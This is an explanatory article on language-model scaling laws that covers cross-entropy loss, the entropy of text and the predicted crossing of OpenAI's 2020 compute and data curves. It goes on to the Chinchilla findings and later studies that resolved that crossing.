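# The predicted breakdown point of language model scaling laws and the entropy of natural text

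## What does a language model's loss measure, and why can it not fall to zero?

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, those resources are the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published such curves from experiments at OpenAI. They noted that two of the curves, extended far beyond the experiments, contradict each other near a trillion parameters, where they cross. They conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, and that its remaining error would approximate the entropy of language, the unpredictability left even for a perfect predictor.

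### Tokens, parameters and training computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before it reaches the model. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The splits depend on spelling, capitals and spacing, so "red" at the start of a line and "red" after a space can be different tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their corpus, WebText2, contained 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Its 16 billion words became 23 billion tokens, averaging 4.3 characters each.

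The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. During training, it processes real text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. N stands for the number of parameters, and D stands for the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers out of N because the trends were cleaner without them.

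Training computation, C, follows from these two. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much again, or four more. Hence the usual estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the amount of computation used to train the model. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations. Papers of that period often state such figures in petaflop-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so training GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days.

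The estimate leaves out the computation used to compare each token with earlier ones, which was typically under a tenth of the total for those models. *ÜberWeb* (2026) still uses the estimate for recent open models. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, it counts only the active parameters in N. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

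An epoch is one full pass through the training data. In their standard runs, Kaplan and colleagues trained each model for 250,000 updates of 524,288 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens. The training set had roughly 22 billion tokens, so each model went through it about six times. The formula for C counts every token processed, including repeats, while dataset size counts only distinct tokens. The two readings of D therefore agree only when training lasts a single epoch.

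### The loss

The error that scaling laws describe is the cross-entropy loss. Write q(xₜ | earlier tokens) for the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came at position t. Over a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln q(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all T positions. The unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

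Suppose a text begins "The cat sat" and continues with the tokens "on", "the" and "mat", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Token | Probability given | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| mat | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Average | | 1.073 |

The loss is 1.073 nats per token. Most of it comes from "mat", the one token to which the model gave a low probability. By comparison, a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats.

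Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of the training data, because a large enough model can memorise its training text and predict it almost perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this. They averaged the loss over stretches of 1,024 tokens, so their figures include both tokens near the start of a stretch, which the model predicts from little context, and tokens near the end, which it predicts from about a thousand earlier tokens.

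### Entropy and the floor under the loss

A loss of zero would require the model to give probability 1 to every token that occurs, and text does not permit this, because the same opening can continue in more than one way. Imagine a passage that continues with "tea" three times out of four and with "coffee" otherwise, where nothing earlier in the passage separates the two cases. A model that gives them 0.75 and 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 0.562 nats. A more confident model, at 0.9 and 0.1, gains a little whenever "tea" comes and loses a lot whenever "coffee" does, and its expected loss is 0.655. Even odds give 0.693. No assignment of probabilities gets below 0.562, and this minimum is the entropy of the continuation:

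H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Here p(x) is the true probability of each possible next token x. The general result takes one line of algebra. The expected loss of a model with probabilities q, on text whose true probabilities are p, is −Σ p ln q. Writing q as p × (q/p) splits the logarithm in two:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is about 0.09 nats for the overconfident model and about 0.13 nats for the model with even odds.

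Training can therefore reduce only the divergence. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) make the same split for each length of preceding text and stress that the entropy term is strictly a property of the data. Extra context never raises the entropy of the next token and usually lowers it, so a predictor limited to ten tokens has a higher minimum loss than one that can use the whole chapter. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this entropy falls as context grows and approaches a limit, the entropy rate.

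Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, also attributes the floor to missing information, meaning anything that affects the output but is absent from the input. A fuller input can supply this information, but a larger model cannot. Majumdar adds that a floor can remain even when a task has a checkable answer. For example, many programs that differ in variable names or layout satisfy the same specification, so a program's exact tokens stay uncertain however well the model captures what the program must do.

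The true probabilities of English are unknown, and counting what follows each long passage can't reveal them because most long passages occur only once. However, a model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus a divergence that cannot be negative, so the loss is an upper bound on the entropy. A better model gives a tighter bound, but its loss alone does not show how far the bound is above the entropy. Researchers have also estimated the entropy of English in other ways, and their results depend on the method and the text.

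### From nats per token to bits per character

Estimates of the entropy of English are usually in bits per character, so a loss in nats per token has to be converted before it can be compared with them. A bit is the unit for base-2 logarithms and equals ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. Dividing the loss by 0.693 gives bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of characters per token gives bits per character. WebText2 averages 4.3 characters per token, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token, or about 0.67 bits per character.

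Many papers measure text in bytes, the units in which computers store it, instead of characters. An unaccented English letter takes one byte in the common encoding UTF-8, so the two measures nearly agree for plain English, while other scripts need two or more bytes per character. *The Pile* (2021), the paper behind a widely used training corpus of the same name, converts loss in nats per token to bits per byte by multiplying it by tokens per byte and dividing by ln 2. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula. The Pile mixes prose with computer code, mathematics and some foreign-language text, and the GPT-2 tokenizer cuts this mixture into shorter pieces than it does WebText2, at 0.293 tokens per byte, or about 3.4 bytes per token. A loss of 2.0 nats per token on the Pile is therefore 0.85 bits per byte, a quarter more information per unit of text than the same loss represents on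 WebText2.

Models with different tokenizers can rank in opposite orders by loss per token and loss per byte. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible bytes has a loss of 5.5 nats per token, while one that spreads it evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8. But a GPT-2 token covers several bytes on average. At the Pile's average number of bytes per token, the byte model's loss is 8 bits per byte and the other's is about 4.6.

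These two models get different scores even though neither has learned anything. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) use this test to argue against the common belief that bits per byte is neutral between tokenizers. A tokenizer that turns frequent strings into single tokens already contains some knowledge of the language, which gives the model an advantage before training. On English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The objection matters most when comparing how much models have learned. It matters less when comparing a score with the entropy of English because, as Schaeffer and Koyejo accept, bits per byte does measure how many bits a tokenizer and model together need to encode a text.

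Loss varies between corpora even when it is converted to a common unit. In tests for *The Pile*, the largest GPT-3 model available scored 0.53 bits per byte on the background sections of US patents, 0.60 on English Wikipedia, 0.99 on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system and 2.02 on a collection of mathematics problems. Part of the spread comes from the texts themselves, since patent prose is more repetitive than chat, and part comes from how closely each corpus resembles GPT-3's training data. A single loss figure does not separate these two effects. A reported loss of 0.6 bits per character therefore means little without the name of the text.

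### Power laws and where they must fail

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss fell as a power law in each of the three resources, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. With X for the resource, the form is

L = (X₀ / X)^α

where X₀ and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log X₀ − α log X, which is the equation of a straight line. On a chart whose two axes are both logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, a power law appears as a line with slope −α. X₀ depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The exponent α sets how fast the loss improves.

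The fitted exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Each halving of the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. A loss that follows this power law falls slowly, but it tends to zero as the model grows.

A pure power law eventually conflicts with the entropy of text because it predicts a lower loss than a perfect predictor could achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that a text has an entropy of 1 nat per token and that a model's loss is now 3 nats per token. With an exponent of 0.076, the power law predicts that the loss will reach 1 nat after a 1.9-million-fold increase in model size and keep falling beyond that. The actual loss must therefore depart from the power law before the model reaches that size.

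A law that respects the floor needs an added constant:

L = L∞ + (X₀ / X)^α

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call L∞ the irreducible loss and the remaining term the reducible loss. They read the first as an estimate of the entropy of the data and the second as an estimate of the divergence. This reading needs an assumption, which they state: with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and computation, the model could reproduce the true distribution exactly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a later study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, contains a version with a separate term for each:

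L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the constant there, which according to the paper "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".

On logarithmic axes, a power law plus a constant looks straight at first and then bends towards the horizontal. Henighan and colleagues clearly saw this bend for tiny images of 8 by 8 pixels. Their fit for model size has a floor of 3.12 nats per token, and the predicted loss at a billion parameters is only about 0.02 nats higher. Far above the floor, the reducible term dominates, and measurements over a limited range may fit a pure power law just as well as one with a constant. Such measurements cannot show how high the floor is or at what scale the bend will begin. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their language data, but wrote that their trends must eventually level off because natural language has non-zero entropy.

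## Why do OpenAI's 2020 curves contradict each other near a trillion parameters?

Kaplan and colleagues published their study on 23 January 2020. Nearly all the models they trained were transformers, the neural-network design behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and most language models since. When a transformer predicts a token, it can directly use every earlier token within a fixed window, which was 1,024 tokens long in most of the runs.

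The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion. The training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to nearly all of WebText2's 23 billion. Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of the models at a fixed number of parameters, trading layers for width, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. Because shape matters so little, a formula for the loss can represent a model by its parameter count, N, alone.

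### Three sets of runs and three curves

For the size curve, L(N), Kaplan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the full corpus until they had almost stopped improving.

For the data curve, L(D), OpenAI trained one model with 36 layers and about 708 million parameters on subsets of the corpus. The model could go through a subset many times, and each run ended when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. After that point a model overfits, which means it learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text.

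Kaplan and colleagues based the compute curve, L(C), on the lowest loss that any of their models had reached with each amount of computation, then corrected for batch size. A larger batch gives a more reliable update, so the model needs fewer updates, but beyond a "critical batch size" most of the extra text is wasted. The critical size doubles with every 13% drop in loss. Most runs had used a fixed batch size, which was wastefully large while the loss was still high. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimated the least computation that would have produced each result, using very small batches. C is this minimum, in PF-days. A run at the critical batch size uses 2C, but finishes in far fewer updates than one with very small batches.

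The three fits, with the loss in nats per token, are:

| Curve | Fitted law | Fall in loss when the resource grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Size | L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Data | L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% |

Without the correction for batch size, the compute exponent was 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the corrected curve for predictions.

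Kaplan and colleagues report that their fits hold over eight orders of magnitude in computation and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. The range for data may be so short because those runs used a single model with 708 million parameters. According to the size curve's constants in the table, that model cannot get below about 2.44 nats, however much text it reads. The data curve reaches 2.44 nats at about 4.5 billion tokens. The runs can therefore have followed the data curve only up to a few billion tokens, and beyond that the curve is an extrapolation.

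Later in 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from a power law. But Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held, and they warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Cagnetta and colleagues offered a theory of the data exponent only in 2026.

### How much text does efficient training use?

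The contradiction comes from combining the data curve with a rule for spending a computing budget. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on much text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows quickly with the budget:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73

In OpenAI's experiments, larger models needed less text to reach a given loss. The best use of a compute budget was to train a very large model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would reach with unlimited training.

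The amount of text follows from the estimate that training takes 6 × N × D operations. A run at the critical batch size uses 2C, so

D = 2C / (6N)

when C is in operations. Since N grows as C^0.73, D grows as C^(1 − 0.73), or C^0.27. Ten times the computation pays for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text.

At a budget of 1 PF-day, the formula gives (2 × 8.64 × 10^19) / (6 × 1.3 × 10^9), or about 2.2 × 10^10 tokens. An appendix to the paper rounds this to

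D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27

The main text instead gives D = 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26. The exponent is almost the same, but the constant is nearly twice what the paper's formula and model sizes give. The paper does not explain this difference, which moves the crossing point considerably.

Both versions assume that the model never sees a token twice. Kaplan and colleagues called this the fastest the dataset can usefully grow with computation, because a run that processes 20 billion tokens cannot use more than 20 billion distinct ones.

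### How much text would prevent overfitting?

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much text a model of a given size needs. They trained models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes and fitted one formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = [(Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D]^αD

If the dataset is unlimited, the term Dc / D vanishes, leaving the size curve. If the model size is unlimited, the term with N vanishes, leaving the data curve. The fitted exponents were αN = 0.076 and αD = 0.103.

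The formula shows how far a limited dataset raises the loss of a given model above what unlimited text would allow. Kaplan and colleagues treated a rise of 0.02 as negligible, because two runs that differed only in their random starting values could differ by that much. Staying within this margin requires

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

where 0.74 is the ratio of 0.076 to 0.103. For a model with a billion parameters, this comes to about 23 billion tokens, roughly the size of WebText2. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much text.

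The best model size N for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, so under this rule the dataset D must grow as C^(0.73 × 0.74), or C^0.54, to keep overfitting negligible. The amount of text used in efficient training grows only as C^0.26 or C^0.27. With each tenfold increase in computation, the dataset must be about 3.5 times as large, but an efficient run uses less than twice as much text. At 1.2 trillion parameters, the rule requires more than 4 trillion tokens, while under the appendix formula the model would train on about 250 billion.

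Kaplan and colleagues concluded that efficiently trained models would eventually overfit even if they never saw the same data twice. Overfitting usually comes from repeating text too often, but a limited sample of text contains limited evidence about the language, and a very large model can use up that evidence in one pass.

The shortage alone does not prove a contradiction. The rule for avoiding overfitting applies to models trained almost to convergence, and efficient training stops well before that, as Kaplan and colleagues noted. The firm contradiction is that the loss predicted for an efficient run falls below the lowest loss achievable with the text it uses.

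### Where the curves cross

Putting D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 into the data curve gives the lowest loss possible with the text that an efficient run reads:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / (2 × 10^10 × C^0.27))^0.095 ≈ 2.12 × C^−0.026

The compute curve, written in the same way, is

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 ≈ 2.66 × C^−0.050

The exponent −0.026 is 0.095 × 0.27 with a minus sign. With the main text's 0.26 it is −0.025, which Kaplan and colleagues rounded to −0.03. In either case the compute curve starts higher and falls about twice as steeply on logarithmic axes, so it must eventually pass below the data curve. Values calculated from the two formulas show this happening:

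| Computation, C (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Lowest loss the text allows, L(D) | Loss predicted from computation, L(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2.12 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10^10 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 1.88 | 2.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^11 | 1.49 | 1.33 |

At 1 PF-day the two predictions are compatible. An efficient run reaches a loss of 2.66 nats, which is above the minimum of 2.12 possible with its training text, because the model is small and training stops early. At a million PF-days, the compute curve predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, which no run can achieve because the minimum possible with its text is 1.49.

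The size curve is not involved in this contradiction, because it predicts a loss of 1.39 nats for a fully trained model with 1.2 trillion parameters, well below the loss at which the other two curves meet.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They called these values highly uncertain and said they could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents.

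The four published values agree only roughly. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 10^12 tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, or about 69,000 PF-days. Halving this to allow for the critical batch size leaves about 35,000, still more than three times the published figure. On the data curve, a loss of 1.7 nats corresponds to about 2 × 10^11 tokens, not the published 10^12.

### How far the crossing moves

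Setting the two formulas equal gives a more exact crossing than the paper prints:

C = (2.658 / 2.118)^(1 / (0.0500 − 0.02565)) ≈ 1.255^41 ≈ 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days

At this budget, the model has 1.2 × 10^12 parameters, is trained on 2.5 × 10^11 tokens, and has a loss of 1.67 nats. All of these values except the number of tokens match the published ones well.

The crossing is uncertain because of the power of 41, which is large because it is the reciprocal of the small difference between the two slopes. A 1% error in the ratio of the two losses at 1 PF-day moves the crossing by about 50%. Two otherwise identical runs could differ by 0.02 nats, which is about 1% of a loss of 2 nats. The fits average over many runs, so they are steadier than any single run, but small changes in them still move the crossing a lot.

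The table below compares the published crossing with recalculated ones, which are not in the paper. Each recalculated value comes from solving the paper's equations with one ingredient changed and the other constants as in the appendix. Where an exponent changes, the curve keeps its original value at 1 PF-day.

| Ingredient changed | Computation (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
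|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 10^4 | 10^12 | 10^12 | 1.7 |
| None (appendix formulas) | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1.67 |
| Token formula from the main text | 1.1 × 10^5 | 6.1 × 10^12 | 8.1 × 10^11 | 1.49 |
| Compute exponent of 0.048 | 2.6 × 10^4 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 3.1 × 10^11 | 1.63 |
| Compute exponent of 0.054 | 3.0 × 10^3 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 1.73 |
| Model-size exponent 5% higher | 3.5 × 10^3 | 6.8 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 1.77 |
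| Model-size exponent 5% lower | 5.3 × 10^4 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^11 | 1.54 |
| Data curve from the joint fit | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 5.8 × 10^11 | 1.42 |

The exponent of 0.054 is Kaplan and colleagues' theoretical prediction for the compute curve, although an appendix gives 0.052 for the same formula. The exponent of 0.048 comes from the fit to GPT-3's training runs, which Henighan and colleagues list as (3.47 × 10^8 / C)^0.048. That fit also gives a lower loss at 1 PF-day, 2.57 nats instead of 2.66. Using only the fit's exponent puts the crossing later than the original estimate, but using the whole fit puts it earlier, at about 5,700 PF-days. The comparison is loose because GPT-3 was trained on a different mixture of text and had a context window twice as long.

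The 5% changes follow a test by Henighan and colleagues, who found the same kind of contradiction in models of small images. They raised and lowered the exponent for the best model size by 5% and described the projections as extremely sensitive to this exponent.

Using the joint formula for size and data shifts the crossing the most. Its data curve, (1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103, is close to the separately fitted curve over the range of the experiments but falls faster beyond it. This moves the crossing to more than 20 times the published amount of computation, outside the stated margin of error. The joint fit is arguably the better guide because it separates the effect of a limited model from that of limited data, while the separate data curve is based on a single model.

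One step in the token formula is also doubtful because it depends on the critical batch size, which would be about 19 million tokens at the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues estimated 1 to 2 million for the largest models they could train, and were not especially confident about values far outside the range they had tested.

The loss at the crossing varies much less than the computation. In the table, the computation ranges from 3,000 to 260,000 PF-days, a factor of almost 90, while the loss stays between 1.42 and 1.77 nats. Both curves are so flat that a large error in the computation changes the loss only modestly. The fits therefore predict the computation at the crossing poorly and the loss somewhat better.

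### What follows from the crossing

Kaplan and colleagues concluded, almost by deduction, that their scaling laws must break down at or before the point where the curves cross. The data curve is meant to give the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given set of tokens, after as many passes over them as help. A model that reads those tokens once cannot do better. If the compute curve predicts a lower loss for that model, at least one of the fits behind the prediction is wrong at that scale.

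The argument doesn't show which fit is wrong. Henighan and colleagues listed three candidates: the compute curve, the data curve and the rule for the best model size. Later work found a large error in the rule for model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* replaced it with a rule in which the best size grows as C^0.50. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the discrepancy between the two rules to the small scale of the 2020 experiments and the way they counted parameters.

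The data curve may also have been too high. To limit overfitting, Kaplan and colleagues used one standard method, dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the signals inside a network during training. They did not tune it for each model and dataset, and they acknowledged that better methods could change their results. If a model can learn more from the same text, the data curve is lower and the crossing comes at a larger scale. The laws would still have to fail eventually, because two straight lines with different slopes always cross.

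Kaplan and colleagues also made an explicit conjecture that the crossing might have "a deeper meaning", as the point where transformer language models reach their best possible performance. Perhaps, they wrote, "we have extracted all of the reliable information available in natural language data" by then. If so, the loss at the crossing would be a rough estimate of the entropy of text per token, and they would expect the trend to level off at or before that point.

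On WebText2, 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character. A predictor with this loss is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens. The 2020 experiments could not settle whether English is really that predictable. Kaplan (2026) returned to the subject almost seven years later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with charts showing losses falling over time for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

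Until the curves cross, a developer can keep enlarging the model while adding text slowly, but after that a larger model brings no benefit unless the amount of text grows much faster. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that this happens because models have by then learned all they can from the text.

The curves also allow a simpler reading, in which the model has too little training text. The data curve does not flatten at the crossing. The same fit predicts that ten times as many tokens would lower the attainable loss from 1.67 to 1.34 nats. If the fit holds that far, the text still contains usable information, and the budget rule gives the model too few tokens to learn it. If the fit does not hold, the position of the crossing is also in doubt. Treating the crossing as an estimate of the entropy of language requires assuming that the data curve is accurate up to that point and levels off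 soon afterwards, and nothing in the experiments indicated this.

### The thought experiment with random tokens

Kaplan and colleagues added a thought experiment about how the loss might level off. If every stretch of training text ended with a string of random tokens, no model could learn to predict those tokens, so they would raise the loss by a constant amount.

Even a perfect predictor has a loss of 10.8 nats on a token picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Adding 95 such tokens to every 1,024 tokens of real text adds about 1,028 nats, or about 1 nat per real token. A model that scored 2.0 nats per real token before would now score 3.0, although it predicts the real text just as well.

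The loss on this altered corpus would approach 1 nat plus whatever floor the original text has, so it would no longer follow a pure power law. Kaplan and colleagues argued that the distance from the noise floor would then be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself. Even a small reduction in that distance might represent a large improvement in the model's abilities.

The random tokens would raise the data curve and the compute curve equally, so they would still cross at the same amount of computation, model size and number of tokens. Only the loss at the crossing would change, from 1.67 to 2.67 nats in this example. Kaplan and colleagues inferred from this that the crossing might be meaningful even if it came after the visible levelling-off.

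That inference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss at the crossing equals the entropy. Natural text has some inherent unpredictability, which acts like the added noise. Finding the crossing properly would require subtracting this unknown floor from the measured losses and fitting power laws to the remainder. Those power laws approach zero but never reach it, so they must cross while some reducible loss remains and the total loss is still above the entropy.

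Henighan and colleagues could estimate the floor for their image models. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, they estimated it at about 2,023 nats per image from the compute trend and about 2,013 from the data trend. When they plotted the two curves with the floor subtracted, the extrapolated lines still crossed.

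## What resolved the contradiction?

In October 2020, nine months after the first scaling paper, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found the same conflict in models of small images. They suggested that the compute curve would bend before passing below the data curve. A 2022 DeepMind study then found that the rule for dividing computation between model size and text was wrong. Under the corrected rule, the predicted crossing of the two curves is too far away to be meaningful.

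### How much can a model learn from one pass?

The image models predict a picture as a sequence of color values, much as a language model predicts text as a sequence of tokens. Each pixel has three values, so a picture of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 tokens. For these pictures, the best model size was

N = 2.8 × 10^8 × C^0.74

with C in PF-days. The number of tokens in an efficient run therefore grows as C^0.26, almost exactly as in the language experiments, and here too the extended compute curve eventually falls below the data curve. The 5% changes that Henighan and colleagues made to the size exponent had such a large effect because the exponent for tokens is one minus the exponent for size. Raising 0.74 by 5% lowers the token exponent from 0.26 to 0.22, a fall of 14%.

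Henighan and colleagues also compared the data curve with learning curves, which show a model's loss as it trains on more tokens. The learning curves lay above the data curve because a model learns less from one pass through the data than from many. But the larger the model, the closer its learning curve came to the data curve.

Henighan and colleagues compared the learning curves of the GPT-3 models with the data curve from January 2020 and found the same pattern. They estimated that the differences in text and context length between the two studies would shift the loss by less than 2%. According to the fitted formulas, the loss of an efficient run at 1 PF-day is 25% above the minimum that its text allows. The gap is only 6% at GPT-3's budget, where the trend fitted to GPT-3's training runs gives 1.73 nats and the data curve gives 1.64 nats for the 300 billion tokens used in training.

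A fixed collection of text contains a limited amount of information that helps to predict new text, and the data curve describes a model that has learned all of it. A small model learns only a fraction of this information on its first pass through a passage, so it would gain from a second pass, while a larger model learns more on the first. When the fraction is low, lowering the loss takes less computation by enlarging the model than by training for longer, which is why the 2020 rule allocates most additional computation to model size.

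However, the fraction cannot exceed one. Suppose a model learns 40% of what its text offers after one pass, and a much larger model learns 80%. No further increase in size can repeat that gain, because only 20% is left. From then on, lowering the loss takes more text. Extending a compute curve fitted to models in the early stage means assuming that the gains from size will continue at the same rate. Far enough out, the curve implies that a model will learn more from its text than the text contains.

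Henighan and colleagues expected the learning curves to merge with the data curve. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data curve, and training for more than one epoch would not help. They called this a plausible hypothesis and said they were not certain how the inconsistency was resolved.

They added that the best balance between model size and data might eventually depend on overfitting. The 2020 rule for avoiding overfitting makes the dataset grow as N^0.74. If efficient runs had to follow this rule, model size would grow as C^0.57 and the dataset as C^0.43. The loss on the data curve would then fall slightly more slowly, by about 9% with each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 11% on the original compute curve. Developers would also have to use much more of their computation to process new text.

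### Model size and text should grow together

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Every run used less than one epoch of data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways:

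- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 amounts of computation, they then found the run with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. At a given budget, a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one reads too little text, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. A parabola fitted to each valley gave the best size, which grew as C^0.49.
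- They fitted their formula with a constant floor and separate terms for size and text to the final losses of all these runs. It implied that the best size grows as C^0.46.

All three exponents are far below the 0.73 estimated in 2020. With an exponent of 0.50, the best use of ten times the computation is a model 3.2 times as large trained on 3.2 times as much text, instead of a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much.

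Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly with a budget of 10^21 operations. They trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the 2020 rule recommended, and another with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model had the lower loss at the end of training.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might contain more of the test text, so they gave more weight to other tests. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

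The formula-based estimate of 0.46 was the least reliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 runs from the colored points in a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They refitted the formula without five outliers and obtained an exponent of 0.51. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early. Their paper had also rounded the constants too coarsely. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. The refitted constants give about 20, which agrees with the other two methods.

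### Why did the 2020 experiments favor large models?

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, because small changes late in training help a model reach a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took losses from partway through it. After 10 billion tokens, for example, the learning rate was still close to its maximum. A run planned to end at that point would have lowered the rate by then and reached a lower loss. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the 2020 study therefore underestimated how well models could do with less text, which contributed to the wrong rule.

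"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" confirmed that the loss is higher when the learning-rate schedule doesn't match the length of the training run. The effect was clear when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. But the paper did not show that correcting the schedule would change the best model size for a given compute budget.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by repeating the 2020 study and correcting its method step by step. They did more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change.

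| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Method of 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Output layer and warmup corrected, other settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

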